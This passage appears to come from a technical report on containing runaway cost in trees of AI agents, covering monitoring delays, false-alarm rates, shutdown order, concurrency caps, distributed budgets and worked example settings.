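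TokenOps has ten policies, each of which pairs a fixed rule with an action. Some change the next call to keep the run going, which Microsoft calls steering. Others halt the run, after which TokenOps refuses all its calls until an operator resumes it. In one test, a research agent received garbled search results with the prices hidden and kept searching. The policies responded in stages:

1. At about 80% of the budget, TokenOps switched the agent to a cheaper model and told it to answer from what it had.
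2. When the next call's highest possible cost no longer fitted, TokenOps shortened the permitted output.
3. At the cap, it halted the run.

Another policy detects when an action keeps producing the same result. It first sends the agent a correction, then halts the run if the repetition continues. A limit on simultaneous calls can queue or reject new ones.

*SPOQ* (2026), a method for coordinating coding agents, recommends a similar sequence, with a warning at 80% of the budget, a slowdown at 90% and a halt at 100%. In one of its case studies, a single runaway agent cost about $15 before anyone detected it.

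Microsoft reports 27 trials of TokenOps with two existing agent systems. The average cost fell 79%, from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. That number rose partly because nothing kept the uncontrolled runs under the cap. Microsoft didn't compare TokenOps with a plain spending cap, so the trials don't show how much the steering adds. It also hasn't reported how often a halt was justified or how much time the checks take.

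### Where the detection delay comes from

The delay between the start of a fault and the end of its effects has four parts. A call has to finish and reach the monitor (reporting). The measurements have to build up until they cross a threshold (averaging). A program or a person has to choose a response (decision), and the agents have to stop (shutdown).

The averaging time depends on the size of the fault. Suppose a tree normally spends *b* dollars a minute, a fault raises this to *r*, and the alarm goes off when the average over the last *W* minutes exceeds *θ*. The average crosses the threshold after

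*t* = *W*(*θ* − *b*) / (*r* − *b*)

minutes. With a ten-minute window, normal spending of 50 cents and a threshold of $2, a fault that raises spending to $3.50 a minute takes five minutes to detect. One that raises it to $30.50 takes 30 seconds, and one that raises it to $1.90 never sets off the alarm. A two-minute window would be five times faster, but it would also react to harmless bursts. One minute at $10.50 brings the two-minute average to $5.50 but the ten-minute average only to $1.50.

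The table gives plausible times for three arrangements. The export intervals are Claude Code's defaults, 5 seconds for logs and 60 seconds for metrics. The other times are assumptions, including the 20 seconds for a model call to finish.

| Part of the delay | Automatic stop, using logs | Automatic stop, using metrics | Person responds, using metrics |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reporting | 25 s | 80 s | 80 s |
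| Averaging | 30 s | 5 min | 5 min |
| Decision | 5 s | 1 min | 30 min |
| Shutdown | 30 s | 30 s | 2 min |
| Total | 1.5 min | About 8 min | About 38 min |

These delays would cost about $1,250, $6,500 and $32,000 for an agent spending $50,000 an hour, like the one in the accounting ledger. A tree that keeps growing would spend more, because its rate rises during the delay. If a person makes the decision, exporting data every 5 seconds instead of every 60 saves less than a minute out of 38. Letting a program pause the run while the person investigates would save almost half an hour.

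### Why most alarms can be false

Stopping runs automatically requires an accurate detector, which is hard to build when faults are rare. Suppose 10 of an operator's 10,000 daily runs are faulty. A detector that catches 90% of faulty runs finds 9 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 9,990 healthy runs, it raises about 100 false alarms, so only 9 of the 109 alarms, or 8%, are real. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need about nine hours to check them all.

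For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag at most 0.09% of healthy runs. This limit has to apply to the whole run rather than to each check. A monitor that checks once a minute, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, would flag 45% of healthy runs that last an hour.

Requiring a second signal reduces false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and were independent of it, about eight real alarms and one false one would remain. But real signals overlap, since a large, legitimate job spends quickly and launches many agents, so it could set off both.

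Whether to stop flagged runs automatically depends on the cost of each mistake. If stopping a healthy run wastes $5 of work, 100 false alarms a day waste $500. Automatic stops are then worthwhile if each of the nine faulty runs would otherwise have spent more than about $56 extra. Pausing a healthy run wastes less than stopping it, because a person can resume it with its work intact. In Acharya's simulation, pausing expensive runs partway reduced the cost at the 99th percentile by up to 61%, with false pauses in 2% to 4% of cases. At 10,000 runs a day, that rate would mean a few hundred unnecessary pauses.

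### Published detection results

*Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025), the closest published test to this problem, reports a false-alarm rate of about 2%. It used 1,575 recorded runs of a stock-market application, 57 of which contained an unproductive cycle.

| Method | Share of bad cycles caught | Share of alarms that were real |
|---|---:|---:|
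| Repeated sequences of calls | 88% | 30% |
| Similar outputs | 91% | 16% |
| Both | 86% | 62% |

Comparing outputs raised many false alarms because the detector classed the price histories of two different companies as similar. The combined method did much better, but if only 10 in 10,000 runs were faulty, about 4% of its alarms would be real. George and colleagues report results for the thresholds that worked best on these same runs, so the detector may do worse on new runs.

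The combined method had an accuracy of 98%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 96.4%. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of up to 98% for a wider set of faults, which is hard to judge for the same reason.

Detectors may not keep working when an operator changes models. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 anomaly detectors on 5,200 multi-agent traces. The detectors relied heavily on labelled examples of faults and generalised poorly across models.

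More research covers agents that will fail their task, a different problem from runaway cost. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure from a coding agent's most recent eight steps. When they aimed to stop no more than 5% of successful runs, the model caught 22.7% to 34.7% of failing ones and saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens. A rule based only on the number of steps saved 10% to 12%, more than half as much as the model.

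Some of these detectors may only be recognising difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every run with its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.9 without looking at any of the runs, but it can't tell which attempts at the same task will fail.

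In comparisons between runs of the same task, detectors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 early in the run. Stopping runs early was worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. With a fixed token budget, choosing which tasks got more tokens worked better than stopping runs partway. For ordinary failures, these results favour deciding before the launch. Runaway cost should be easier to detect, because a run that has spent 100 times the usual amount stands out whatever its transcript contains.

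Developers can also find some loops before running anything. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches source code for loops with no effective limit. In one project, the code kept calling the model as long as each reply contained a request for a web search. The program reported 74 problems in 6,549 agent projects, and the researchers confirmed 68. It can't replace a monitor, because it doesn't look for agents that fail to make progress in ways the code can't reveal. But developers have to review its false alarms only when the code changes, rather than every day.

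### The shutdown procedure

Once someone decides to stop a tree, the order of the steps matters:

1. Block new launches and new model calls for everything under the root.
2. Cancel every agent in the tree, including those still in a queue.
3. Account for model calls already in progress.
4. Save partial results.
5. Search for agents that are still running.

The harness has to block new launches before it cancels running agents, because a parent may treat a cancelled child as a failure and start a replacement, much as the surviving processes in a fork bomb replace the killed ones. The harness can mark the root as stopped and check the mark before every launch and every call. It has to check again when a new agent joins the tree, to catch launches that were already under way when the mark was set.

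The scope of a stop command varies between products. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing `/stop` in a chat cancels the agent's work and all its active descendants. But `chat.abort`, a command for other programs, doesn't stop the children unless the caller names a particular run. When a user clicks stop on an agent in Slack, Slack ends any message the agent is still writing and notifies the application, which has to stop the remaining work itself. Cloudflare offers two forms of subagent, and only one gives the parent a run registry, cancellation and cleanup.

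A stop command should also report what it failed to stop. OpenClaw treats an incomplete cancellation as an error and reports how many child agents stopped and how many didn't. A harness that reports success once it has sent the stop requests could leave an agent running unnoticed.

A provider may still charge for a cancelled model call, because it may already have done the work. Anthropic notes that records of aborted requests may lack token counts, so the harness should keep the money for those calls reserved until the bill arrives. If a call is nearly finished, it may be better to let it complete and save the text, since the operator will probably pay for most of it anyway. The harness must not execute any tool call in that reply.

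Saving partial results reduces the harm of a false alarm. Bernstein's *Per-ticket cost cap* documents a tool that stops an agent at its next tool call, writes its unfinished state to a file and tries to post a summary where the task came from. Wang and colleagues measured the benefit of reusing saved work by restarting every stopped run, using one model and a sensitive alarm. Among runs that would have succeeded without the alarm, 27.5% failed when restarted from nothing, compared with 8.8% when the new run could use the old one's edits.

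The timing of the stop mattered too. Stopping the agent immediately could leave an edit half-finished, and 18.8% of those runs then failed. Waiting until the agent had gone five steps without another edit worked better. Waiting makes sense when the alarm is doubtful, but not when the agent is spending hundreds of dollars a minute.

Finding agents that are still running after a shutdown is the step most likely to need manual work. In OpenClaw, children keep running when their parent finishes or times out, so a time limit on the root doesn't end the tree. Restarting the program doesn't reliably end it either, because OpenClaw can resume subagents that the restart interrupted, though an explicit stop is permanent. OpenClaw's list of active agents can also be incomplete, because it drops an unfinished run after a set period, usually two hours, if OpenClaw can't verify that anything still owns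 that run.

An operator should look for agents that carry the root's identifier and have no recorded end, then check whether spending under that root has stayed flat for several minutes. Giving each large tree its own API key adds a safeguard, because revoking the key blocks new model calls even from agents missing from the harness's records.

### Scopes and restart limits

Structured concurrency is a style of programming that prevents orphans. A program opens a scope, starts tasks inside it and can't leave the scope until all of them have ended. Cancelling the scope cancels every task in it, including those in nested scopes. Python calls such a scope a "task group", and the Python library Trio calls it a "nursery".

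In a harness built this way, no agent could deliver its final answer while a child was still running, and cancelling the root would reach the whole tree. One stuck child could hold up every agent above it, so each scope also needs a deadline. Task groups normally cancel the remaining tasks when one fails, which would be wasteful if one of 20 research agents hit an error. The harness can avoid this by returning the error to the parent as an ordinary result.

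Scopes also conflict with background launches, where a child's report arrives in a later turn. Attaching the scope to the whole request instead of a single turn would solve this. But a scope can't directly control work on another machine. Cancelling the local task may only stop the program from waiting for a remote agent, unless the task's cleanup code also cancels that agent.

Erlang, a programming language designed for telephone systems, has a safeguard against a related problem, restarting failed work indefinitely. An Erlang supervisor is a process that starts other processes and restarts them if they crash. If the restarts exceed a limit, by default one in five seconds, the supervisor stops all of those processes and then itself, and the supervisor above it handles the failure.

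A harness could limit retries of failed subagents in the same way, but it would need a much longer time window. An agent that takes two minutes to fail can never reach a limit of three restarts in one minute. Limiting the number of retries per request would be safer.

Restart limits also multiply from level to level. If a supervisor allows three restarts, its child can run four times. If the supervisor above it also allows three restarts, the child can run 4 × 4 = 16 times, and a third level raises this to 64. At $1.83 per run, the cost of Avilla's example session, 64 runs cost about $117. Counting all retries against one limit for the whole tree avoids this.

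### What a shutdown leaves behind

Stopping a tree doesn't refund completed calls, recall emails, make disclosed data private again or restore files that have no backup. A rented server keeps costing money after the agent that rented it has stopped, and a scheduled job or queued message can start new work later. In OpenClaw, commands that an agent deliberately started in the background also keep running after a stop.

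For these effects, the detection delay lasts until someone deletes the server or the scheduled job. Tagging every outside resource with the root's identifier when the agent creates it makes cleanup much faster. The DN42 operator, for example, could have searched the Amazon account for the tag to find everything the agent had set up.

A shutdown can also cause damage by interrupting a change halfway. If an agent moves money between two accounts with separate tool calls, shutting it down between the calls leaves one account debited and the other unchanged. Stopping only at tool-call boundaries doesn't prevent this, but using a single tool that makes both changes in one database transaction does, because the database applies either both or neither.

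## Which control scales to larger trees, and how to set the two together

Shutting down a tree costs less while the tree is small, and admission limits determine how large it can get before a monitor reacts. Suppose a root agent runs 20 subagents at a time to work through a long list of items. Each subagent runs for five minutes at 5 cents a minute, and the root then replaces it if any items remain. A healthy run uses 60 to 120 subagents and costs $15 to $30. Then a fault makes the root replace every finished subagent with two.

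### Growth during the detection delay

Without a concurrency cap, the number of subagents doubles every five minutes. The first 20 cost $5, the next 40 cost $10 and the next 80 cost $20. With a cap of 20, the tree costs at most $1 a minute.

| Time until the tree stops | Spending without a cap | Spending with a cap of 20 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | $5 | $5 |
| 15 minutes | $35 | $15 |
| 30 minutes | $315 | $30 |
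| 60 minutes | $20,475 | $60 |

In general, let *N* be the number of agents at the start, *c* the cost of each per minute, *L* how long each one lives and *g* the number that replace it. After a delay of *D* minutes (a whole number of lifetimes), an uncapped tree has spent

*N* *c* *L* (*g*^(*D*/*L*) − 1) / (*g* − 1),

while a tree with a cap of *C* has spent at most *C* *c* *D*. The delay is an exponent in the first formula and only a multiplier in the second, so a cap turns exponential growth into linear growth.

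Capping the tree makes it feasible for people to monitor it. An operator who can afford to lose $50 has about 17 minutes to stop the uncapped tree and 50 minutes to stop the capped one. Doubling the acceptable loss to $100 adds less than five minutes for the uncapped tree and another 50 minutes for the capped one.

The capped figure also doesn't depend on *g*. If the root replaced each subagent with three, half an hour would cost $1,820 without a cap and still $30 with one. Nobody knows in advance how bad a fault will be, so this fixed limit may matter more than the saving in any single case.

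The formula assumes a limit on *c*. The agent in the accounting ledger spent more than $800 a minute by itself, and a cap of 20 such agents would be no protection. Each agent also needs its own spending limit.

A cap can also hide the fault. The capped tree spends $1 a minute, the same as a healthy one, so an alarm on the spending rate would never go off. But a healthy root requests 20 launches every five minutes and gets them all, while the faulty one requests 40 and the harness refuses 20. The monitor should therefore count refusals. If the harness queues the extra requests instead, the monitor should track the length of the queue, which grows by 20 every five minutes.

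Linear growth can still be expensive in a large tree. A job that needs 2,000 subagents at once costs $100 a minute, so limiting the loss to $30 would mean stopping the tree within 18 seconds.

### What a launch request reveals

A cap controls how many subagents run but not which ones. When the root requests a launch, the harness has only a description of the work, and pointless work can have a sensible description. A cap also applies only to launches that pass through it.

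Suppose the root requests 100 subagents, of which 60 would be useful, and the harness can't distinguish those from the other 40. A cap of 68 launches admits about 41 useful subagents and 27 wasteful ones, at a cost of $17. Changing the cap changes how many of each kind are admitted, but about 60% of those admitted are useful wherever it is set.

A perfect monitor that stopped each wasteful subagent after one minute would also bring the bill to $17, and all 60 useful subagents would finish. Real monitors are much worse, especially early in a run, so the example shows the most monitoring could gain.

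There is good evidence that cost is hard to judge in advance. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models from 2025 attempt 500 coding tasks four times each. The most expensive attempt at a task typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Human experts' estimates of how long a task would take predicted token use only weakly. About 7% of the tasks they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour.

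The models predicted their own token use poorly, even after inspecting the code. The best correlation between predicted and actual tokens was 0.39, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. Every model also tended to guess too low, so a harness that reserved whatever an agent asked for would often reserve too little. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task, although GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

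Even a correct cost estimate wouldn't show which work is useful. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four attempts at each task by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents viewed and edited the same files repeatedly much more often, which a monitor can measure but a launch check can't.

Forecasts of token use improve once a run is under way. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, trained a small predictor on recorded runs and updated its forecast after every model call. For GPT-5.4 on coding tasks, its average error was 144,000 tokens before the start and 80,000 during the run. Part of that drop is automatic, because the tokens already used are no longer uncertain. But GPT-5.4's own estimates improved much less, with the error falling from 152,000 to 126,000.

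Ouyang and colleagues also replayed 288 recorded runs and stopped them according to the forecasts. This used 21.3% fewer tokens than a fixed budget, and the same share of runs finished. The replay didn't measure whether those runs had solved their tasks. On an unfamiliar kind of task, the predictor did worse than the agent's own estimate until the researchers gave it 20 examples.

### When a monitor can guarantee a limit

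A monitor can guarantee a spending limit only by working as an admission check. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses mechanisms that watch a program's steps and end the program if the next step would break a rule. These mechanisms have no information about future steps, so they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a run breaks at a definite step, with no later step able to repair the breach.

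"Never spend more than $50" is a safety property because any run that breaks it has a first call that takes the total past $50. "Eventually finish the task" is not, since an agent that has failed for hours might still succeed.

To enforce the $50 limit, the monitor has to stop the run before that call. This requires an upper bound on the call's cost, which a reservation provides. A monitor that adds up costs afterwards can enforce only a looser limit, because calls already in progress still add to the total.

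No monitor of this kind can enforce a rule against wasted work, because whether a search was useful may depend on how the agent later uses the results. An operator can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on making the same call five times. Schneider points out that a stricter rule also forbids some acceptable runs, and in the extreme case allows none. Khan's harness came close to this extreme when it kept 30 sessions within their cap by refusing to run them.

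In practice, Schneider's result requires that the monitor see every relevant step, that the program be unable to tamper with the monitor, and that the monitor be able to stop whatever breaks the rule. The last condition fails when the passage of time alone breaks the rule. For example, a monitor can't guarantee that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource, because it can't stop time. Rented servers pose a similar problem, since their charges keep rising after the harness stops the agent. The harness has to either reserve the cost of the whole rental or be able to shut the server down.

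Monitors used together enforce all of their rules, so an operator can add a depth cap, a concurrency cap and a budget independently. Their false refusals also accumulate, because a launch has to pass every check.

### Trees that spread over several machines

Inside one harness, a check takes negligible time. When agents run on several machines, the machines have to share information about the total.

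The simplest way to enforce a limit is with a central counter. Uber, the ride-hailing company, handles hundreds of millions of requests a second. It says that in the most common design for limiting web traffic, each request increments a count in a shared store. Cloudflare's *Build a rate limiter* warns that a single global counter slows down distant callers and limits the whole system to the counter's speed. It recommends a separate counter for each user, room or service.

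This design suits agents better than web requests because each tree can have its own counter and model calls are slow. If 2,000 agents each make a call every ten seconds, the counter handles 200 reservations and 200 settlements a second. A round trip of 50 milliseconds would add half a percent to a ten-second call.

The harness can also reduce traffic to the central counter. Zhang distinguishes a reservation, which sets money aside, from a preliminary check, which only rejects requests that can't fit. Each machine could make the preliminary check against a recent copy of the balance and contact the counter only about requests that might fit.

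The first version of TokenOps showed that purely local counters don't work for a shared budget. In Alauda's *Configuring Token Quotas*, the gateway that forwards model calls instead adds the token count from each response to a shared store.

*Notes on Amazon's DynamoDB USENIX ATC'22 Paper* (uvdn7) describes a compromise used by Amazon's database service DynamoDB, the subject of *Amazon DynamoDB* (Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022). The machines that route requests hold small local allowances and refill them only occasionally from a central service. A tree of agents could lease parts of its budget to machines in the same way.

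Leases leave some money idle. If each launch reserves 80 cents, a machine with 79 cents left can't start anything. Across 20 machines, that could leave almost $16 unused, which is about a third of a $50 budget but only 0.3% of a $5,000 budget. Leases are therefore better for large trees. Dividing the whole budget among the machines at the start can leave far more idle, just as fixed allowances for subagents can.

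*Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, by Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, describes limiters at several sites that cooperate to hold network traffic to one global rate. That approach suits a limit on calls per minute, where an excess soon passes. It is riskier for a total budget, because any excess is permanent.

Monitoring also becomes more expensive as a tree spreads, but the cost depends on what it measures:

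| Method | Work as the tree grows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One counter per tree | Two messages per model call | Launches stop if the counter fails |
| Leased shares | Occasional refills | Money sits idle on quiet machines |
| Spending totals from each machine | One number per machine per interval | Always at least slightly out of date |
| A model that reads transcripts | Grows with all the text the agents produce | False alarms multiply |

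False alarms become more likely as a tree grows. If a monitor has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each agent, it raises at least one false alarm in 18% of trees with 20 agents, 75% of trees with 136 and nearly every tree with 1,000. An alarm about one agent in a large tree should therefore pause only that agent. Signals from the whole tree, such as total launches or refusals, are a better reason to stop all the agents.

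Admission control scales better for limiting total cost, because one check per call works for a tree of any size or shape. Monitoring is needed to judge the work itself, which gets harder with each added agent.

### Using measurements to set the limit

A harness can change its limits after setting them. Network engineers combined admission control with measurement in the 1990s, when they had to decide how many audio and video connections a link could carry. Each new connection declared its worst-case traffic. The cautious method was to add up these declarations, which left links mostly empty because few connections reached their worst case.

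*A Measurement-based Admission Control Algorithm for Integrated Services Packet Networks* (Jamin, Danzig and colleagues, 1997) used the declared worst case only for new connections and measured those already running. In simulations with fairly smooth traffic, this raised link use from 46% to 80%. With very bursty traffic, link use rose from 2% to 62%, and the average number of connections rose from 18 to 466. No packet exceeded its delay limit in these runs, but the researchers had tuned the measurement window for each simulation to achieve that.

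The window controls how quickly measurements replace declarations. The system counts a newcomer at its worst case until a full window has passed. In one test, lengthening the window fiftyfold cut link use from 82% to 68% and the longest delay from 25 milliseconds to 5. With an infinitely long window, the method would rely on declarations alone, like a pure reservation system.

Jamin and colleagues warn that measurement is unreliable when there are few connections or when they all become busy at once. Both are likely in a tree of agents, since subagents share a model and often most of a prompt. With 80-cent reservations, a $50 budget admits at most 62 subagents at a time. If the harness reserved the measured average of 25 cents instead, it would admit 200, and a fault that raised every subagent's cost to 80 cents would bring the bill to $160. A safer design keeps the reservations as they are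 and uses measurements to adjust the number of agents running.

*HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) does this with a program that sits between the agents and the model provider. The program raises the concurrency cap by half a slot at a time while responses are fast, and halves it when they slow down or fail. If at least half of recent requests have failed, it blocks all requests for ten seconds and then tries a single one.

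HiveMind was motivated by an incident in which 3 of 11 parallel Claude Code agents failed with connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. In six simulated tests with 10 to 50 agents, 73% to 100% of agents failed without HiveMind and 0% to 18% with it.

The concurrency cap doesn't account for most of HiveMind's benefit. In a simulation of the 11-agent incident, 9 agents failed when HiveMind used only the cap, 7 failed when it used everything except automatic retries, and none failed when it used everything except the cap. The simulated agents stopped at the first error that reached them, so retries were bound to matter. The numbers are also small, and with the full system, two agents failed in one test of this scenario and none in another. The researchers haven't yet tested HiveMind against a commercial provider under heavy load or across several machines.

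HiveMind's cap would not contain the faulty root in the example. The root's subagents get fast, successful responses, so HiveMind would keep raising the cap to its fixed maximum. GitLab's *Gitaly Adaptive Concurrency Limit*, a design for the company's code-storage service, also moves its limit between a fixed minimum and maximum. GitLab regards reaching either one as a likely sign that something is wrong, and an alarm on the same condition would be useful for agents too.

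Bernstein's *Orchestrator hardening primitives* describes a cap that falls by one when more than 20% of recent tasks fail and rises by one, up to a fixed maximum, after about two minutes with fewer than 5% failing. This helps when a tree keeps replacing agents that crash, but not when every agent reports success on pointless work.

Measurements can also set the cap before a run. Wang, Kassem and Barker (2026), in *When, Which, and What to Fork*, ran many attempts at the same coding task on one shared model server. The server stores the agents' contexts in a fixed amount of memory, and all the agents slow down when it fills up. The researchers set aside 15% of the memory for growth and divided the rest by the typical length of a context in earlier runs:

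563,712 × 0.85 / 17,894 ≈ 26.8.

This predicted that 26 agents would fit. For a batch of 64 attempts, 26 was also the fastest cap they tried:

| Agents running at once | Average time for 64 attempts |
|---:|---:|
| 64 | 222 minutes |
| 32 | 146 minutes |
| 26 | 91 minutes |
| 16 | 103 minutes |

For a batch of 128, lowering the cap from 64 to 32 halved the time and raised the share of successful attempts from 25% to 49%. An operator who runs models on rented or owned hardware may therefore get more work done by refusing launches. Customers of a model provider can't measure its memory, so they have to rely on response times and errors, as HiveMind does.

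The researchers then had later agents start from the saved progress of earlier ones instead of from scratch. At the same caps, the batch of 64 finished in 20% less time and the batch of 128 in 37% less. The new policy also changed when agents started, and a test that matched the starting times was inconclusive, so the saved progress may not explain the gain. Most of the evidence comes from one task. On 13 others, mostly with a single run of each method, the policy was faster on 11 but had a lower success rate on 6.

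### Settings for the example

Suppose the operator of the job with 20 subagents sets a budget of $50 for them and a separate allowance for the root's own calls. A subagent normally costs 25 cents, and none has needed more than 80 cents. The harness reserves 80 cents at each launch, stops any subagent that spends it all, and returns the unspent part when a subagent finishes.

After *n* subagents have finished at the usual cost, the budget has room for

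(50 − 0.25*n*) / 0.80

at once, rounded down. The concurrency cap of 20 is the tighter limit until 136 have finished. By then they have cost $34, and reservations for 20 more take up the other $16. After that, the number that can run shrinks. If nobody intervenes in the faulty run and each batch starts together, it proceeds like this:

| Minutes since the start | Subagents finished | Spent | Subagents in the next batch |
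|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | $0 | 20 |
| 30 | 120 | $30.00 | 20 |
| 35 | 140 | $35.00 | 18 |
| 40 | 158 | $39.50 | 13 |
| 50 | 180 | $45.00 | 6 |
| 60 | 190 | $47.50 | 3 |
| 80 | 197 | $49.25 | 0 |

A healthy run uses at most 120 subagents, so it never reaches the slow part. The faulty run takes 45 minutes to spend its last $14.25, which gives the operator more time to respond. Reserving only 40 cents per subagent would keep 20 subagents running until 168 had finished, but the harness would stop any subagent that needed more.

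The remaining settings could be:

| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | 1 | The items are independent, so subagents have no need to launch others |
| Total launches | 200 | Stops the run if the cost records are too low |
| Pause new launches | More than 10 refusals in five minutes | A healthy root gets every launch it asks for |
| Alert a person | $35 spent | No healthy run costs more than $30 |
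| Shut down the tree | More than 20 subagents running, or spending above $4 a minute | Something has probably bypassed the limits |

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* uses a default depth of 3 to leave room for tasks that need several levels. This job would need a depth of 2 only if each subagent had to launch another to check its work. The depth cap wouldn't stop the fault, because the root launches every subagent itself.

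The pause on refusals does most to limit the loss. When the first 20 subagents finish, the root requests 40 more, and the harness admits 20 and refuses 20. The refusals trigger the pause after five minutes, and the subagents already admitted finish five minutes later. By then the fault has cost $10, and the subagents spend nothing more while a person investigates. If the alarm was false, the root can resume after only a delay.

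The alert at $35 covers faults that cause no refusals, such as a root that keeps replacing subagents one for one after the list has run out. The harness could also tell the root to finish when spending reaches $35. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes a system that tells its model how much budget remains after each tenth is spent, and orders it to finish at nine tenths. In this job, nine tenths is $45, and by then only six subagents can still run. An order at $35 would leave the root more choice about what to complete.

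The harness uses the shutdown values to check that the other limits are working. Even if 20 subagents each used their full 80 cents in five minutes, they would spend only $3.20 a minute. A higher rate, or a twenty-first subagent, suggests that pausing launches won't be enough, so the harness should cancel everything and revoke the tree's API key.

The harness can lower the cap of 20 when the provider returns errors and raise it again as the errors clear, but it shouldn't raise the cap above 20 without the operator's approval. If subagents have authority outside a sandbox, the operator also needs a separate risk budget.

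A job ten times larger would need a cap of 200 and a budget of $500. The same fault would then cost $100 before the paused tree emptied. To limit the loss to about $50, the harness would have to cancel the running subagents at the first alarm instead of letting them finish, and a false alarm could then waste up to $50 of good work.
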